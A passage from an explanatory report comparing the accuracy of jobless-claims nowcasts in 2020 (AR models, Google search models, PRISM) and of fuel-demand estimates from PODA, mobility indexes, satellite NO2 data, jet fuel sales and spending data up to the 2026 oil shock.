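The declarations panel was the most accurate model in the next two weeks. The national AR model then had the smallest error on 11 and 18 April, and the state-level AR model had the smallest from 25 April to 9 May. The state search model was the most accurate in the final week.

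The AR models' errors in late March were surprisingly large even for a shock of this size. For the week ending 28 March, the national model predicted 1.7 million claims, although the Department of Labor had just published 2.9 million for the week before. In the 22 years of data used to fit the model, jumps in claims had usually faded, so it predicted that this one would too.

The naive forecast does not have this problem. Its RMSE over the ten weeks, calculated from the same first-published figures, is about 1.38 million. Of the five models, only the declarations panel beat that, with an RMSE of 1.02 million. The other four ranged from 1.63 to 2.00 million. By mean absolute error, which gives less weight to the largest misses, the national AR model also slightly beat the naive forecast.

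The panel's success calls for caution because Larson and Sinclair published their first version in June 2020, when it was already known that claims had surged soon after the declarations. A forecaster in late March would have had to choose declarations over other possible signals, such as school closures or case counts, with far less evidence.

The other reason is a discrepancy in the sample sizes. The panel starts with the week ending 1 February, so the nowcast for 28 March should use eight weeks of data, or 416 observations. Larson and Sinclair list 468, which is nine weeks and would include the week they were predicting. This may be only a labelling error. But if the nowcasts used coefficients estimated on all 468 observations, the errors of 27 and 4 percent are smaller than anyone could have achieved at the time. The 2022 journal version reached the same conclusions about which models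 were best.

### 103 search terms, refitted every week

Borup and colleagues used far more search data. They started with 15 phrases that a Google advertising tool linked to "unemployment", such as "file for unemployment", and added the searches that Google Trends listed as related to each. This gave them 270 different terms, and they had 103 left after dropping those with too few searches. They made this selection with data up to the end of 2014, so data from the test period, which began in 2015, could not influence it. To reduce the sampling noise in Google's index, they downloaded every series ten times and used the average.

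Each of the five models (a lasso, an elastic net and three neural networks) used 722 predictors, and Borup and colleagues made a new estimate on each of the ten days before the official release. The table shows the average of the five models for the whole test period, January 2015 to August 2020. The last column is the relative error for raw claims multiplied by the AR model's RMSE:

| Estimate made on | Days of the week covered by searches | Relative error, adjusted claims | Relative error, raw claims | RMSE, raw claims |
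|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (nowcast) | 0 | 0.842 | 0.747 | 425,000 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.757 | 0.660 | 376,000 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 0.690 | 0.603 | 343,000 |
| Thursday | 3 | 0.712 | 0.588 | 207,000 |
| Friday | 4 | 0.618 | 0.577 | 203,000 |
| Saturday | 5 | 0.532 | 0.504 | 178,000 |
| Sunday (backcast) | 6 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 173,000 |
| Monday | 7 | 0.502 | 0.434 | 153,000 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 163,000 |
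| Wednesday | 5 | 0.483 | 0.501 | 177,000 |

The largest one-day improvement came on Thursday, when the RMSE for raw claims fell from about 343,000 to 207,000. The error relative to the AR model hardly changed, because the main new information that day was the official figure for the previous week, which the AR model also used. From Thursday to the following Monday, four more days of search data reduced the RMSE by another quarter. Accuracy for raw claims then declined as search data from the next week replaced data from the week being estimated.

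Every model had a lower RMSE than the AR model on every day, for both raw and adjusted claims. In the January 2021 working paper, the ratio of a model's RMSE to the AR model's ranged from 0.368, for the two-layer network's Monday backcast of raw claims, to 0.975, for the one-layer network's Thursday nowcast of adjusted claims. In the 2023 journal version, Borup and colleagues again found that accuracy improved as they added more recent searches.

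Adding ten daily financial and news series, such as stock returns, the gold price and an index of policy uncertainty, improved the predictions slightly at best and often made them worse.

As Borup and colleagues refitted their models each week, the most important predictors changed. In models fitted to data up to the end of 2019, the previous week's claims were the most important predictor. The useful search terms were mixed and included "workers compensation" and "unemployment indiana". Once the data included the surge in claims, the models gave more weight to terms about applying for benefits, such as "how to file for unemployment".

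They measured this shift by calculating how much a model's prediction changes as each predictor moves through its past values, then dividing by the total for all predictors. In the lasso's Monday backcast, the search terms' combined share rose from 77 percent in data up to 2019 to 100 percent in data that included the pandemic, so the previous week's claims no longer influenced the prediction. Searches from the latest Saturday alone accounted for 73 percent.

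The two-layer network's early nowcast predicted more of the first jump in claims than the lasso's did, because the network relied more heavily on searches before the crisis. In the data up to 2019, searches had a 92 percent share in the network's Monday nowcast and a 57 percent share in the lasso's. The same reliance seems to explain why the network's Monday and Tuesday nowcasts had larger errors than the lasso's in early April.

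Borup and colleagues also found that the gains over the AR model grew as claims rose above their pre-pandemic average. But their table has identical coefficients for raw and adjusted claims, almost certainly because of a copying error, so it supports the result for only one of the two series.

### PRISM from March to July

PRISM applies a lasso to past claims and 25 search terms. Its developers also tested it on 18 weeks of the pandemic, divided into six three-week windows. The table shows errors relative to the naive forecast. BSTS is the only other method shown that uses search data.

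| Weeks ending | PRISM | BSTS | BATS | TBATS | RMSE of naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March to 4 April | 0.684 | 0.543 | 1.701 | 1.862 | 2,362,454 |
| 11 to 25 April | 0.257 | 0.838 | 1.498 | 0.432 | 932,295 |
| 2 to 16 May | 0.607 | 0.910 | 0.505 | 0.425 | 488,192 |
| 23 May to 6 June | 0.538 | 0.749 | 1.104 | 1.497 | 232,074 |
| 13 to 27 June | 0.574 | 1.009 | 2.617 | 4.496 | 59,761 |
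| 4 to 18 July | 0.629 | 1.327 | 2.640 | 1.817 | 105,392 |

*Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* reports errors that put PRISM first in four of the six windows, although its text gives the number as five. BSTS was more accurate in the first window and TBATS in the third. The count is also four with mean absolute errors. The paper correctly states that PRISM was the only method to beat the naive forecast in every window.

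They did not include a plain AR model in this test. Larson and Sinclair's nowcasts cover the first three windows, so it is possible to calculate relative errors for their models over the same weeks:

| Model | 21 March to 4 April | 11 to 25 April | 2 to 16 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| BSTS | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Declarations panel | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Searches, national | 0.86 | 2.29 | 1.30 |
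| AR, national | 1.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| AR, states | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

In the first window, the two methods that used a full week of searches had the lowest errors. This comparison favours them, because their data are complete only after the week ends, whereas Larson and Sinclair made their nowcasts on Thursday. From mid-April, a regression on three past values of claims was at least as accurate as PRISM. The two sets of errors are not fully comparable, because Larson and Sinclair predicted the first-published figures and PRISM's developers appear to have used revised ones. With only three weeks in each window, the gap between 0.21 and 0.26 means little, but the gap between 0.61 and 0.15 in May is stronger evidence of a real difference.

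### Why did searches help in one study and not in another?

Larson and Sinclair concluded that other models outperformed those with Google searches in nearly all periods. Borup and colleagues found that searches improved accuracy substantially. Both made nowcasts on Thursdays with the same official data, so their set-ups are fairly easy to compare:

| | Larson and Sinclair | Borup and colleagues |
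|---|---|---|
| Search terms | "unemployment" | 103 terms |
| Days of searches | Average of the previous week, average of Sunday and Monday | Seven separate days, Wednesday to Tuesday |
| Past claims in the search models | None | Last week's |
| AR model | Three past values, in logarithms, data since 1998 | One past value, latest ten years |
| Test period | 10 weeks | About 290 weeks |
| RMSE relative to the AR model, raw claims | 1.00 (national), 1.01 (states) | 0.52 to 0.71 |

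The disagreement is partly about how to measure errors. Larson and Sinclair compared mean absolute errors, which were 43 percent higher for the national search model than for the national AR model. The two models' RMSEs were practically equal. The search model was much more accurate in the two weeks with the largest AR errors after the initial jump, and less accurate in most of the others.

The lengths of the test periods matter less than the benchmarks, since the spring of 2020 accounts for nearly all the squared error in both periods. Borup and colleagues' AR model had an RMSE of 352,507 for raw claims on Thursdays. A naive forecast, which repeats the last figure, would have had an RMSE of roughly 265,000 over the same period, based on PRISM's figures for March to July 2020 and a typical error of 28,000 in calm weeks. By this estimate, the AR model's RMSE was about a third higher than the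 naive forecast's.

This is probably a side effect of refitting. Claims doubled from 2.9 to 5.8 million in the week ending 28 March, and least squares gives very heavy weight to such an extreme pair of weeks. The refitted AR model then greatly overestimated claims in the first half of April.

With the naive forecast as the benchmark instead, the average of Borup and colleagues' five models had a relative error of about 0.78 on Thursdays and 0.58 on the following Monday, while Larson and Sinclair's national search model had a relative error of 1.18. This gap is smaller than in the published comparisons.

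Leaving out past claims explains little of the national search model's remaining error. When Larson and Sinclair added them, the model's mean absolute error fell only from 1.34 million to 1.28 million.

The number of search terms is a more likely explanation. People also search for "unemployment" because of the news, and a single series contains more sampling noise than an average of many. Larson and Sinclair found that replacing "unemployment" with "file for unemployment" made little difference, but that using both terms together improved the national nowcast. *A babel of web-searches* found a similar pattern in monthly unemployment rates in several countries. Searches on the topic "unemployment" alone rarely improved much on a simple time-series model, but automatically selecting from a large set of related searches did in virtually every country.

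The way Larson and Sinclair's national model grouped days of search data may also have affected its accuracy. The model had one coefficient for the previous week's searches and another for the current week's first two days. In the last set of estimates, these were −2.1 and +3.5. Because the signs were opposite, the prediction depended heavily on the difference between two noisy averages, which may be why it was 60 percent too low one week and 48 percent too high the next. Larson and Sinclair also tried a single average of the latest seven days, which did worse.

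Borup and colleagues gave each day its own coefficient and used penalties to control the noise. Neither group tested its model with the other's search terms, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the extra terms and how much from the daily data.

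## How accurate were models of fuel demand in 2020?

There is much less evidence on the accuracy of fuel demand models in 2020 than on that of jobless claims models. The main US model correctly projected that gasoline demand would not fully recover before October, but its scenarios for late September ranged from 78 to 95 percent of normal. The official figure was 91 to 93 percent. Phone data on people's movements, which traders hoped would measure demand almost immediately, showed the direction of the recovery but were a poor guide to its size.

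### Search data before the pandemic

In *Online big data-driven oil consumption forecasting with Google trends*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) first tested whether Google searches were related to global oil consumption. They used cointegration tests, which check whether two drifting series keep a stable relationship, and a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series help predict the other. They then added the useful search terms to several common forecasting methods, which significantly improved predictions of both the level and direction of consumption.

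In *How to improve oil consumption forecast using google trends from online big data?*, Choi and Shin (2022) note that Yu and colleagues used only three search terms, and start with 17 themselves. They predicted monthly US oil consumption from 2004 to September 2019, keeping roughly the last 28 months for an out-of-sample test. A lasso dropped every term except "fossil fuels". A penalized vector autoregression that included this term had an RMSE 20 percent lower than an AR model's one month ahead and 16 percent lower six months ahead. Its average error one month ahead was 1.32 percent of consumption, compared with 1.65 percent for the AR model.

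Searches may not account for all of this improvement. People probably look up "fossil fuels" more often for school assignments than because they plan to drive, so searches for the term may mostly reflect the time of year. The model with searches could also use 12 months of past consumption, while the AR model used however many months a statistical criterion selected. The main comparison does not include a penalized model without searches, which would have separated the two effects. Neither study covers the pandemic.

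### How PODA works

The Pandemic Oil Demand Analysis (PODA) model was an attempt to project US gasoline demand from the course of the pandemic itself. Ou, He and colleagues (2020) built it at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, with partners including MIT, Argonne National Laboratory and the oil company Aramco, whose research centre sponsored the study. The model works in four steps:

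1. An outside epidemic model projects the number of infections.
2. A neural network uses infections, government orders and demographic data to predict how much people's travel will change from its level before the pandemic.
3. A second module converts the change in travel into vehicle miles.
4. The same module converts the miles into gasoline.

For example, suppose Americans would normally use 9.4 million barrels of gasoline a day, and the model predicts that they will drive 20 percent fewer miles. If they use the same amount of fuel per mile, demand will be 0.8 × 9.4, or about 7.5 million barrels a day.

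The network has 42 inputs and two hidden layers of 25 neurons each, according to Green Car Congress' *Machine learning PODA model projects the impact of COVID-19* (2020). Its neurons replace negative values with zero, as in the earlier example of a network for jobless claims. With a single output, it would have 1,751 weights. That is small for a neural network, but the pandemic was only a few months old, so there was very little data on how infections and lockdowns affect travel. Infections were also high that spring while government orders were strict, which makes it hard for any model to separate their effects.

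Only the last two steps could produce a nowcast. Given this week's travel data, the second module estimates this week's gasoline use before EIA publishes its figure. Ou and colleagues instead used the whole chain to project demand about three months ahead, so an error in the infection forecast carries over into the travel estimate and then the gasoline estimate. They also left out any extra driving that low oil prices might have encouraged.

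Because nobody knew how the pandemic would develop, ORNL researchers ran the model with optimistic, reference and pessimistic paths for infections. They combined these with different government policies, including one in which states never reopened. Federal Laboratory Consortium's *ORNL machine learning helps predict COVID-19 impact on fuel demand* (2020) describes another scenario, in which states reopened four weeks later than they did. The model projected that gasoline demand would then be lower at first but return to normal sooner, because fewer people would become infected. Official data cannot confirm this result, since the later reopening never happened.

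### PODA's projections and the official figures

The journal *Nature Energy* published the PODA study in July 2020 and an *Author Correction* (2020) later that year. One way to judge the projections is to compare them with product supplied, EIA's measure of fuel demand. These figures are from the Federal Highway Administration's *Weekly Motor Fuel Report* (2020), which converts EIA's weekly data on gasoline into gallons, and from a later edition by the Federal Highway Administration. Here they are in barrels:

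| Week ending | Gasoline supplied (million barrels a day) | Share of the same week in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2020 | 9.70 | 103% |
| 3 April | 5.07 | 52% |
| 15 May | 6.79 | 72% |
| 19 June | 8.61 | 91% |
| 7 August | 8.88 | 89% |
| 25 September | 8.53 | 93% |
| 4 December | 7.60 | 86% |

Gasoline supplied fell by almost half in three weeks. The naive forecast was furthest off in the week ending 27 March, when it was 2.2 million barrels a day too high. This was a severe error for a series that usually changes by a few percent a week, but proportionally much smaller than the errors for jobless claims that month.

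In PODA's reference scenario, demand would rebound quickly in May, then grow slowly, and was unlikely to return to normal before October. The official data fit this general pattern. Demand rose from 72 percent of its 2019 level in mid-May to 91 percent in mid-June, and was only slightly higher in late September.

Neither the project page nor Oak Ridge's summary of the study compares PODA with a naive or AR forecast. The official data make a rough comparison possible. The projections appear to start in mid-May, so a naive forecast from the same time would assume that the gap to 2019 stayed at its mid-May level:

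| Late September 2020 | Share of normal gasoline demand |
|---|---|
| PODA, optimistic scenario | About 95% |
| PODA, pessimistic scenario | About 78% |
| Naive forecast from the week ending 15 May | 72% |
| Official figure, week ending 25 September | 93% |
| Official figure, four weeks ending 25 September | 91% |

"Normal" means projected demand without a pandemic in the PODA row and demand in the same weeks of 2019 in the other rows. The two should be close, because gasoline supplied from October 2019 to mid-February 2020 was only 0.3 percent higher than a year earlier.

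Both of PODA's scenarios were closer to the official figure than the naive forecast, which assumed that demand would stay at its mid-May level. That forecast was easy to beat because demand was recovering fast. Extending the recovery in a straight line would also have been inaccurate. Between early April and mid-May, demand rose by about 3.4 percentage points a week relative to 2019, and at that rate it would have returned to normal by mid-July. PODA's reference scenario predicted that demand would keep recovering but would not be back to normal by then.

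A more serious limitation is that the scenarios differ by 17 percentage points, or about 1.6 million barrels a day. A refinery deciding how much gasoline to make would have needed to know which scenario was more likely, but the scenarios had no probabilities attached. The outcome was much closer to the optimistic scenario, though that was clear only afterward.

In the pessimistic scenario, a second wave of infections from mid-June to August would push gasoline demand down again, though not as far as in April. The US did have a second wave that summer, but gasoline supplied stayed between 8.4 and 9.2 million barrels a day from mid-June to late September. The real wave may have been milder than the scenario's. A given rise in infections may also have kept fewer people at home in July than in March, which a network trained on data from the spring could not have predicted. This could have happened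 because governments did not repeat the strictest orders or because people had become used to the risk.

By August the naive forecast was much harder to beat. Ou and colleagues last updated their projections on 14 August, using EIA data up to 7 August, when demand was 89 percent of its 2019 level. Repeating this percentage for each of the next 14 weeks would have given an RMSE of about 3 percentage points, with a largest miss of 5.4 points. The shortfall from 2019 then widened to 14 percent in early December, after the period the August update covered.

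### Requests for directions are not miles driven

On 14 April 2020, Apple (2020) began publishing an index of requests for directions in Apple Maps, which compares each day's total with that of 13 January 2020. Oil traders were interested because gasoline demand had just collapsed and the official figures were always several days old. In *Transportation Data Points to Gasoline Demand Recovery*, DTN, a company that sells market data, took the index as a sign that gasoline demand might recover faster than expected, because Americans were returning to their cars but not to public transport.

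Many traders soon lost confidence in the index, according to Reuters' *Traders Thought Apple Had 'the Holy Grail' of Oil Data, but the Quest Continues* (2020). Gasoline futures rose before Memorial Day (25 May) and fell afterwards. Reuters reports that official gasoline demand dropped nearly 6 percent in the holiday week, which made several traders discount Apple's data. But the official series shows a 4 percent rise in gasoline supplied in the week ending 29 May compared with the week before, according to a Federal Highway Administration table from 3 June. That week is therefore poor evidence against Apple's index, whatever caused futures to fall.

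The traders' more general objection, that Apple counted requests for directions rather than miles, is stronger. People rarely need directions to work. Suppose 100 people commute without directions and 20 ask for directions to somewhere else. If half the commuters start working from home and the other 20 people still travel, trips fall from 120 to 70, or by 42 percent, while the index does not change. Michael Tran, an analyst at the bank RBC, told Reuters that commuters' habits were one reason RBC's analysts found traffic data from the navigation company TomTom more reliable. Matt Sallee, who managed an energy fund, still used Apple's figures but combined them with other sources. The hedge fund partner John Kilduff preferred to wait for EIA's report.

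The baseline was another problem because 13 January was a Monday in midwinter, when people drive less than in summer, and Apple did not adjust for the season. S&P Global reported that driving requests in Germany, the UK, France, Italy and Spain averaged 33 percent above the baseline in the week to 8 July 2020. They were also about 18 percent above their level in the second half of February. Yet the International Energy Agency estimated that gasoline demand in Italy and France was more than 20 percent below normal for the season. Anyone who used the index to measure fuel demand would have wrongly concluded that demand had fully recovered.

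### Google's index as a nowcast

Google published a different measure, the number of visits to places such as shops, workplaces and transit stations. The International Energy Forum's *Oil Demand Outlooks in Times of a Market Dislocation* (2021) used it to estimate fuel demand because official statistics on gasoline and diesel were far behind. By March 2021, the main international database had January figures for only 52 of 117 countries.

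The International Energy Forum, an intergovernmental organization, had mobility and fuel data for 57 countries. It weighted each country's mobility by its share of 2019 fuel demand and used the past relationship between mobility and fuel demand to estimate demand in months that lacked fuel data. It estimated that gasoline and diesel demand in the 57 countries rose by 1.2 million barrels a day in February and 1.1 million in March, from about 87 to 93 percent of its pre-pandemic level. Its report calls the correlation very strong in many countries but gives no out-of-sample errors.

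Fuel demand and mobility can be strongly correlated but change by different amounts. In January 2021, US mobility was 27 percent below its baseline, while gasoline and diesel demand was only about 11 percent below its level in early 2019. A model that assumed equal changes would have underestimated demand by 18 percent. A regression can correct for this by estimating how much demand falls for each percentage-point drop in mobility, if the relationship is stable.

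Diesel is one reason why it may not be, since trucks burn much of this fuel and many kept running while people stayed at home. According to an EIA analysis reprinted in Fuels Market News (2021), US demand for distillate (diesel and heating oil) depends more on freight than on personal travel, and home deliveries probably helped support it. Construction and heating use distillate too. The right coefficient therefore depends on how much of each fuel a country burns, and it changes when freight and personal travel recover at different times.

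According to Google's notes, its index may also contain a lasting shift up or down in some regions, beginning between 11 and 18 April 2020. This was close to the low point for gasoline demand, so a model could mistake the shift for a real change in travel. Google later changed its calculations for several kinds of places, effective 17 August 2020.

### After the companies stopped publishing

Both indexes ended in 2022. Apple's last data are for 13 April, according to Rearc's *COVID-19 Apple Mobility Trends Reports*. Google ended its index on 15 October, and its *See how your community moved differently due to COVID-19* (2022) says that the old data will remain public. Researchers can still use them to test models on the pandemic, but a nowcast that depended on either index could no longer produce new estimates, including during the oil shock of 2026.

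Apple's series also covers only 27 months, nearly all of them affected by the pandemic, so it contains almost no information about how requests for directions relate to fuel demand in ordinary times. The relationship was probably changing even during the pandemic. BQ Prime's *Google Mobility, Covid's Most-Tracked Indicator, Is Signing Off* (2022) reports that the link between Google's index and economic activity was thought to have weakened as people adapted. A model fitted in spring 2020 would therefore have needed refitting well before the series ended.

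### Fuel consumption in the 50 states

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of COVID-19 on Transportation Infrastructure Funding*, modelled fuel consumption to estimate how much the pandemic would reduce states' fuel tax revenue, which helps pay for roads. They collected 5,800 monthly observations covering all 50 states from January 2012 to August 2021, and used 70 percent to fit four models and 30 percent to test them.

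The predictors were fuel tax rates, population, the state, the month of the year and the number of months since the lockdown of April 2020. They did not include mobility or infections. The score is R², the share of the variation in consumption that a model explains. The last column, calculated from the rounded R² values, shows each model's RMSE relative to that of the linear regression:

| Model | R² | Relative error |
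|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.989 | 0.89 |
| Linear regression | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | 0.979 | 1.22 |
| Neural network | 0.936 | 2.14 |

Gao and colleagues write that the decision tree was the best model, with a score of 0.989, but their results table gives that score to the random forest, which they also used for their projections. The random forest's error was about 11 percent lower than the linear regression's and less than half the neural network's.

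The high R² scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the variation is between large and small states. Suppose three states use 1,000, 300 and 50 million gallons a month, and a model overestimates each by 10 percent. The squared errors add up to 10,925 and the squared differences from the average of 450 add up to 485,000, so R² is 1 − 10,925 / 485,000 = 0.977. A model can therefore be off by 10 percent in every state and still score almost as well as the decision tree. Gasoline demand in summer 2020 differed from a year earlier by roughly the same percentage.

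Gao and colleagues do not state whether they split the data into training and test sets at random or by date. With a random split, the model would have been trained on data from most of the months in the test set, including data from other states for the same month, so it could reproduce the collapse of April 2020 without being able to predict it.

They used the forest to project gasoline consumption up to December 2024 and concluded that fuel tax revenue in some states would be 10 to 15 percent below its earlier level for at least one or two years. But a forest cannot extend a trend beyond its data. The latest data are from 16 months after the lockdown, so the projection for every later month is the same as for month 16, apart from seasonal effects and changes in population or tax rates. This amounts to assuming that the recovery stopped in August 2021.

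## Can satellites, vehicle data and card spending measure fuel demand sooner?

Satellites and connected vehicles can supply estimates of fuel demand within days, but there is little public evidence on how accurate those estimates are. In a ten-country test, satellite readings of air pollution improved monthly estimates of oil demand, mostly in 2020 and mostly in models that did badly without them. During the 2026 oil shock, an estimate based on consumer spending came out five weeks after the official weekly figures and probably exaggerated the fall in US gasoline demand in March.

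### Fuel demand from the air

Engines run hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine, and the product soon turns into nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). Satellites can detect this gas because it absorbs some of the sunlight that the ground reflects. It lasts only a few hours to a day in the lower atmosphere, so most of the NO₂ over a city comes from fuel burned nearby and recently. *Can satellites predict oil demand?*, a February 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Bricongne, Macalos and colleagues, tests whether these readings improve nowcasts of oil demand. Coal and gas plants also produce NO₂, so the readings rise when power companies burn more coal, even if oil demand has not changed.

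The European Space Agency's Sentinel-5P satellite passes over each place once a day, at about 13:35 local solar time, and its data begin in July 2018. Clouds, snow and a low sun make 10 to 40 percent of the readings unusable, depending on the country. Bricongne and colleagues dropped every reading with a quality score below 0.75 out of 1 and averaged the rest within 40 kilometres of each city centre.

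The agency releases two versions of each reading. A quick version comes out within hours and uses weather forecasts to correct for wind and temperature. A more reliable version uses the actual weather and takes about a week. The city index combines the two:

index = (quick readings for the latest 8 days + later readings for the 20 days before) / number of usable readings

If clouds hide a city on 2 of the 8 days and 5 of the 20, the computer divides by the 21 clear days. The national index combines up to 25 cities with more than 275,000 inhabitants each.

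Averaging over 28 days removes noise and the weekly traffic pattern, but it also loses some of the speed that makes daily data attractive. If pollution halves overnight, the index is only 12.5 percent lower a week later.

### Ten countries, 2020 to 2024

The test covered Australia, China, France, India, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the UK and the US. The simplest model with satellite data was

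change in oil demand_t = β0 + β1 × change in oil demand_(t−2) + β2 × change in NO₂_t + error

All changes are monthly and in logarithms. The model uses oil demand from two months earlier because official figures arrive about two months late. The AR benchmark is the same model without NO₂. A richer benchmark adds industrial production, producer prices, new car registrations and temperature.

Bricongne and colleagues made one nowcast for each month from January 2020 to December 2024, refitting the models each time. The first fits had at most 18 months of data. They fitted each model on data up to the previous month, although the official figure for that month would not yet have been published. For example, a forecaster in April 2020 could not have trained a model on March's oil demand.

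This table shows how much adding NO₂ changed the RMSE of the linear models:

| | Against AR model | Against richer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-country average, 2020–2024 | −26% | −22% |
| Ten-country average, 2020 | −31% | −25% |
| Ten-country average, 2021–2024 | −8% | −14% |
| US, 2020–2024 | −29% | −36% |
| US, 2020 | −38% | −39% |
| US, 2021–2024 | −8% | −17% |

The US figures for the separate periods correct an apparent misprint in the paper, which lists US gains over the AR model of 38 percent in 2020, 39 percent in 2021 to 2024 and 29 percent for the whole period. These cannot all be right, because the gain for the whole period must lie between the gains for its parts. Two columns seem to be swapped for every country except Australia and China, and switching them back makes the country figures match the published averages.

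Bricongne and colleagues write that the gains outside the pandemic were statistically significant for the US, China and Spain. With the column order corrected, the gains were significant against both benchmarks for China, India and Spain, but against neither for the US.

The results also varied widely by country. Over the whole period, adding NO₂ data to the AR model lowered its error by 61 percent in China and 55 percent in Spain, but by only 1 percent in France and the UK. In South Korea, it raised the error by 3 percent.

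A more basic problem for the US is that neither benchmark includes EIA's weekly figures for product supplied, so the study does not test whether satellites add anything to them. Its results are more useful for countries that publish no fuel demand figures for months.

### A better model left less for the satellite to add

Bricongne and colleagues repeated the test with support vector regression (SVR), which bases each prediction on how closely the current month resembles past ones:

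prediction = b + Σ a_i × exp(−γ × d_i²)

Here d_i is the distance between the current month's predictors and those of past month i, and a_i is that month's weight. With γ = 1, an identical month has a similarity of 1, a month at distance 1 has 0.37 and a month at distance 3 has about 0.0001. When the current month is unlike any past month, the sum is close to zero, so the prediction is close to the constant b. The method chooses the weights by ignoring small errors and penalizing larger ones in proportion to their size rather than their square.

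They also tried a neural network with 420 neurons in its first layer and 210 in its second, averaging five training runs. These are the average changes in RMSE for 2020 to 2024:

| Change to the model | AR model | Richer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Add NO₂ to the linear regression | −26% | −22% |
| Replace the linear regression with SVR, without NO₂ | −40% | −54% |
| Add NO₂ to the SVR | −3% | −3% |
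| Add NO₂ to the neural network | – | −2% |

Replacing the linear regression with support vector regression reduced the error far more than adding satellite data did. After that change, the satellite data lowered the error by only 2 or 3 percent.

SVR cut the error by 40 percent even when its only input was oil demand two months earlier. Nearly all of its advantage over linear regression came in 2020, and the two methods were about equally accurate in 2021 to 2024. Bricongne and colleagues attribute the success of SVR and neural networks to a nonlinear relationship between oil demand and its predictors, but the simpler explanation that SVR is less sensitive to extreme months is at least as likely. A few such months can dominate a least-squares regression fitted to only 18 to 30 months of data.

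With NO₂ included, the neural network's error was on average 50 percent lower than the linear regression's and 9 percent lower than the SVR's. But in China it was 21 percent higher than the SVR's.

### Satellites against mobility and search data

Bricongne and colleagues also used linear models to compare satellite NO₂ data with Google's mobility index, the Oxford Stringency index of government restrictions and Google searches for "oil consumption". Over the five years, the NO₂ model's average error was 1 percent lower than that of the mobility and restrictions models and 13 percent lower than that of the search model. The mobility and restrictions models did somewhat better than the NO₂ model in 2020, but from 2021 on the NO₂ model did 10 to 20 percent better than all three.

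NO₂'s later advantage is partly artificial, because neither the mobility nor the restriction data run beyond 2022. Bricongne and colleagues filled in the rest by assuming a gradual return to normal, so for about half of the months from 2021 to 2024, NO₂ was compared with assumed values.

The results also varied widely by country. For the US, the satellite model's error was 48 percent higher than with mobility data and 44 percent higher than with the restriction index. The satellite model beat the restriction index on average only because of South Korea, where NO₂ lowered the error by 94 percent. Across the other nine countries, the satellite model's error was about 9 percent higher than with the index.

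### Jet fuel at Copenhagen Airport

A fuel distributor knows what it sold yesterday, so it does not have to wait for official data or infer demand from pollution. It does have to decide how much to buy for the coming month. In *Data-driven jet fuel demand forecasting*, Contini, Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2025) used daily sales from Denmark's largest aviation fuel distributor, which supplied about 35 percent of the airlines flying through Copenhagen Airport. They forecast each of the next 30 days, updated the models with the actual sales and repeated this twice, so the test covered 90 days.

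They compared several kinds of models:

- SARIMA extends the seasonal AR model by also using its own recent errors, here with a weekly pattern. SARIMAX adds outside predictors, such as the number of scheduled flights.
- Prophet, which Facebook developed, adds up a trend that can change slope, seasonal patterns and holiday effects.
- The other two are an LSTM neural network and a hybrid, which uses an LSTM to predict the errors of a SARIMA or SARIMAX model.

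Their main score divides each miss by the average of the actual and predicted values. If an airline buys 110 tonnes and the model predicted 90, the error is 20 / 100 = 20 percent. These are the average daily errors, in percent:

| Model | Uses flight data | Flag carrier | Low-cost carrier | All customers at the airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | No | 17.0 | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| SARIMAX | Yes | 29.2 | 12.6 | 6.4 |
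| Prophet | No | 23.2 | 21.5 | 7.8 |
| Prophet | Yes | 23.6 | 19.7 | 7.6 |
| LSTM | No | 22.0 | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| LSTM | Yes | 22.0 | 12.4 | 7.3 |
| Hybrid | Airport only | 17.7 | 17.6 | 6.6 |

The neural network was the best model only for the low-cost carrier, and even there it barely beat SARIMA. The airport total was the easiest series to predict, probably because the errors for different airlines partly cancel out.

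Flight data improved every type of model for the airport as a whole. For the flag carrier, whose schedule in the database was unreliable, adding the data raised SARIMA's error from 17 to 29 percent. Contini and colleagues conclude that outside predictors help when they are reliable. The low-cost carrier fits that conclusion poorly, because its schedule was accurate but the flight data improved only Prophet.

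The distributor's own method, which relied on expert judgement, had an error of 17.5 percent for the airport. Every model did much better, although Contini and colleagues do not say whether the company's figure covers the same 90 days. They also scored the models on single days, but the company needs the total for the month. If a model is too high on some days and too low on others, its monthly error can be much smaller than 6 percent.

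### Two readings of March 2026

The US and Israeli war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. US gasoline prices rose about 25 percent by the end of March and 50 percent by May, according to PBS's *study lower income americans are using less gas*. Forecasters needed to know quickly how much less people would drive.

On 28 May 2026, Energy Aspects argued in *High-frequency data show limited consumer demand response to higher oil prices* that US drivers had barely reacted. Its main evidence for gasoline is an estimate from Kayrros, based on data that connected vehicles transmit as they drive. Energy Aspects had finished buying Kayrros a week earlier, so it was promoting its own product. It contrasts the estimate with "institutional research" based on card spending or broader consumer spending, which put the fall in demand in March at up to 3 percent from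 a year earlier.

Energy Aspects does not name that research, but the figure matches one in *Same Shock, Different Roads?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. The post used purchases by a panel of 200,000 consumers instead of card records. The 3 percent also appears to be the fall from February to March, not a comparison with March 2025.

### From dollars to gallons

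Spending data are in dollars, so economists have to divide by a price to estimate how much fuel people bought:

estimated gallons = spending at gas stations / average pump price

The New York Fed economists found that gasoline spending rose by over 15 percent in March. The gasoline component of the consumer price index rose even more, so after adjusting for prices they estimated that consumption fell by 3 percent.

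The adjustment goes wrong when drivers look for cheaper fuel. In this invented example, there are two stations, both raise prices by 20 percent, and drivers buy 100 gallons in each month:

| | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| Price at the expensive station | $3.20 | $3.84 |
| Price at the cheap station | $2.80 | $3.36 |
| Average of the two prices | $3.00 | $3.60 |
| Gallons bought at the expensive station | 50 | 30 |
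| Gallons bought at the cheap station | 50 | 70 |
| Total spending | $300.00 | $350.40 |
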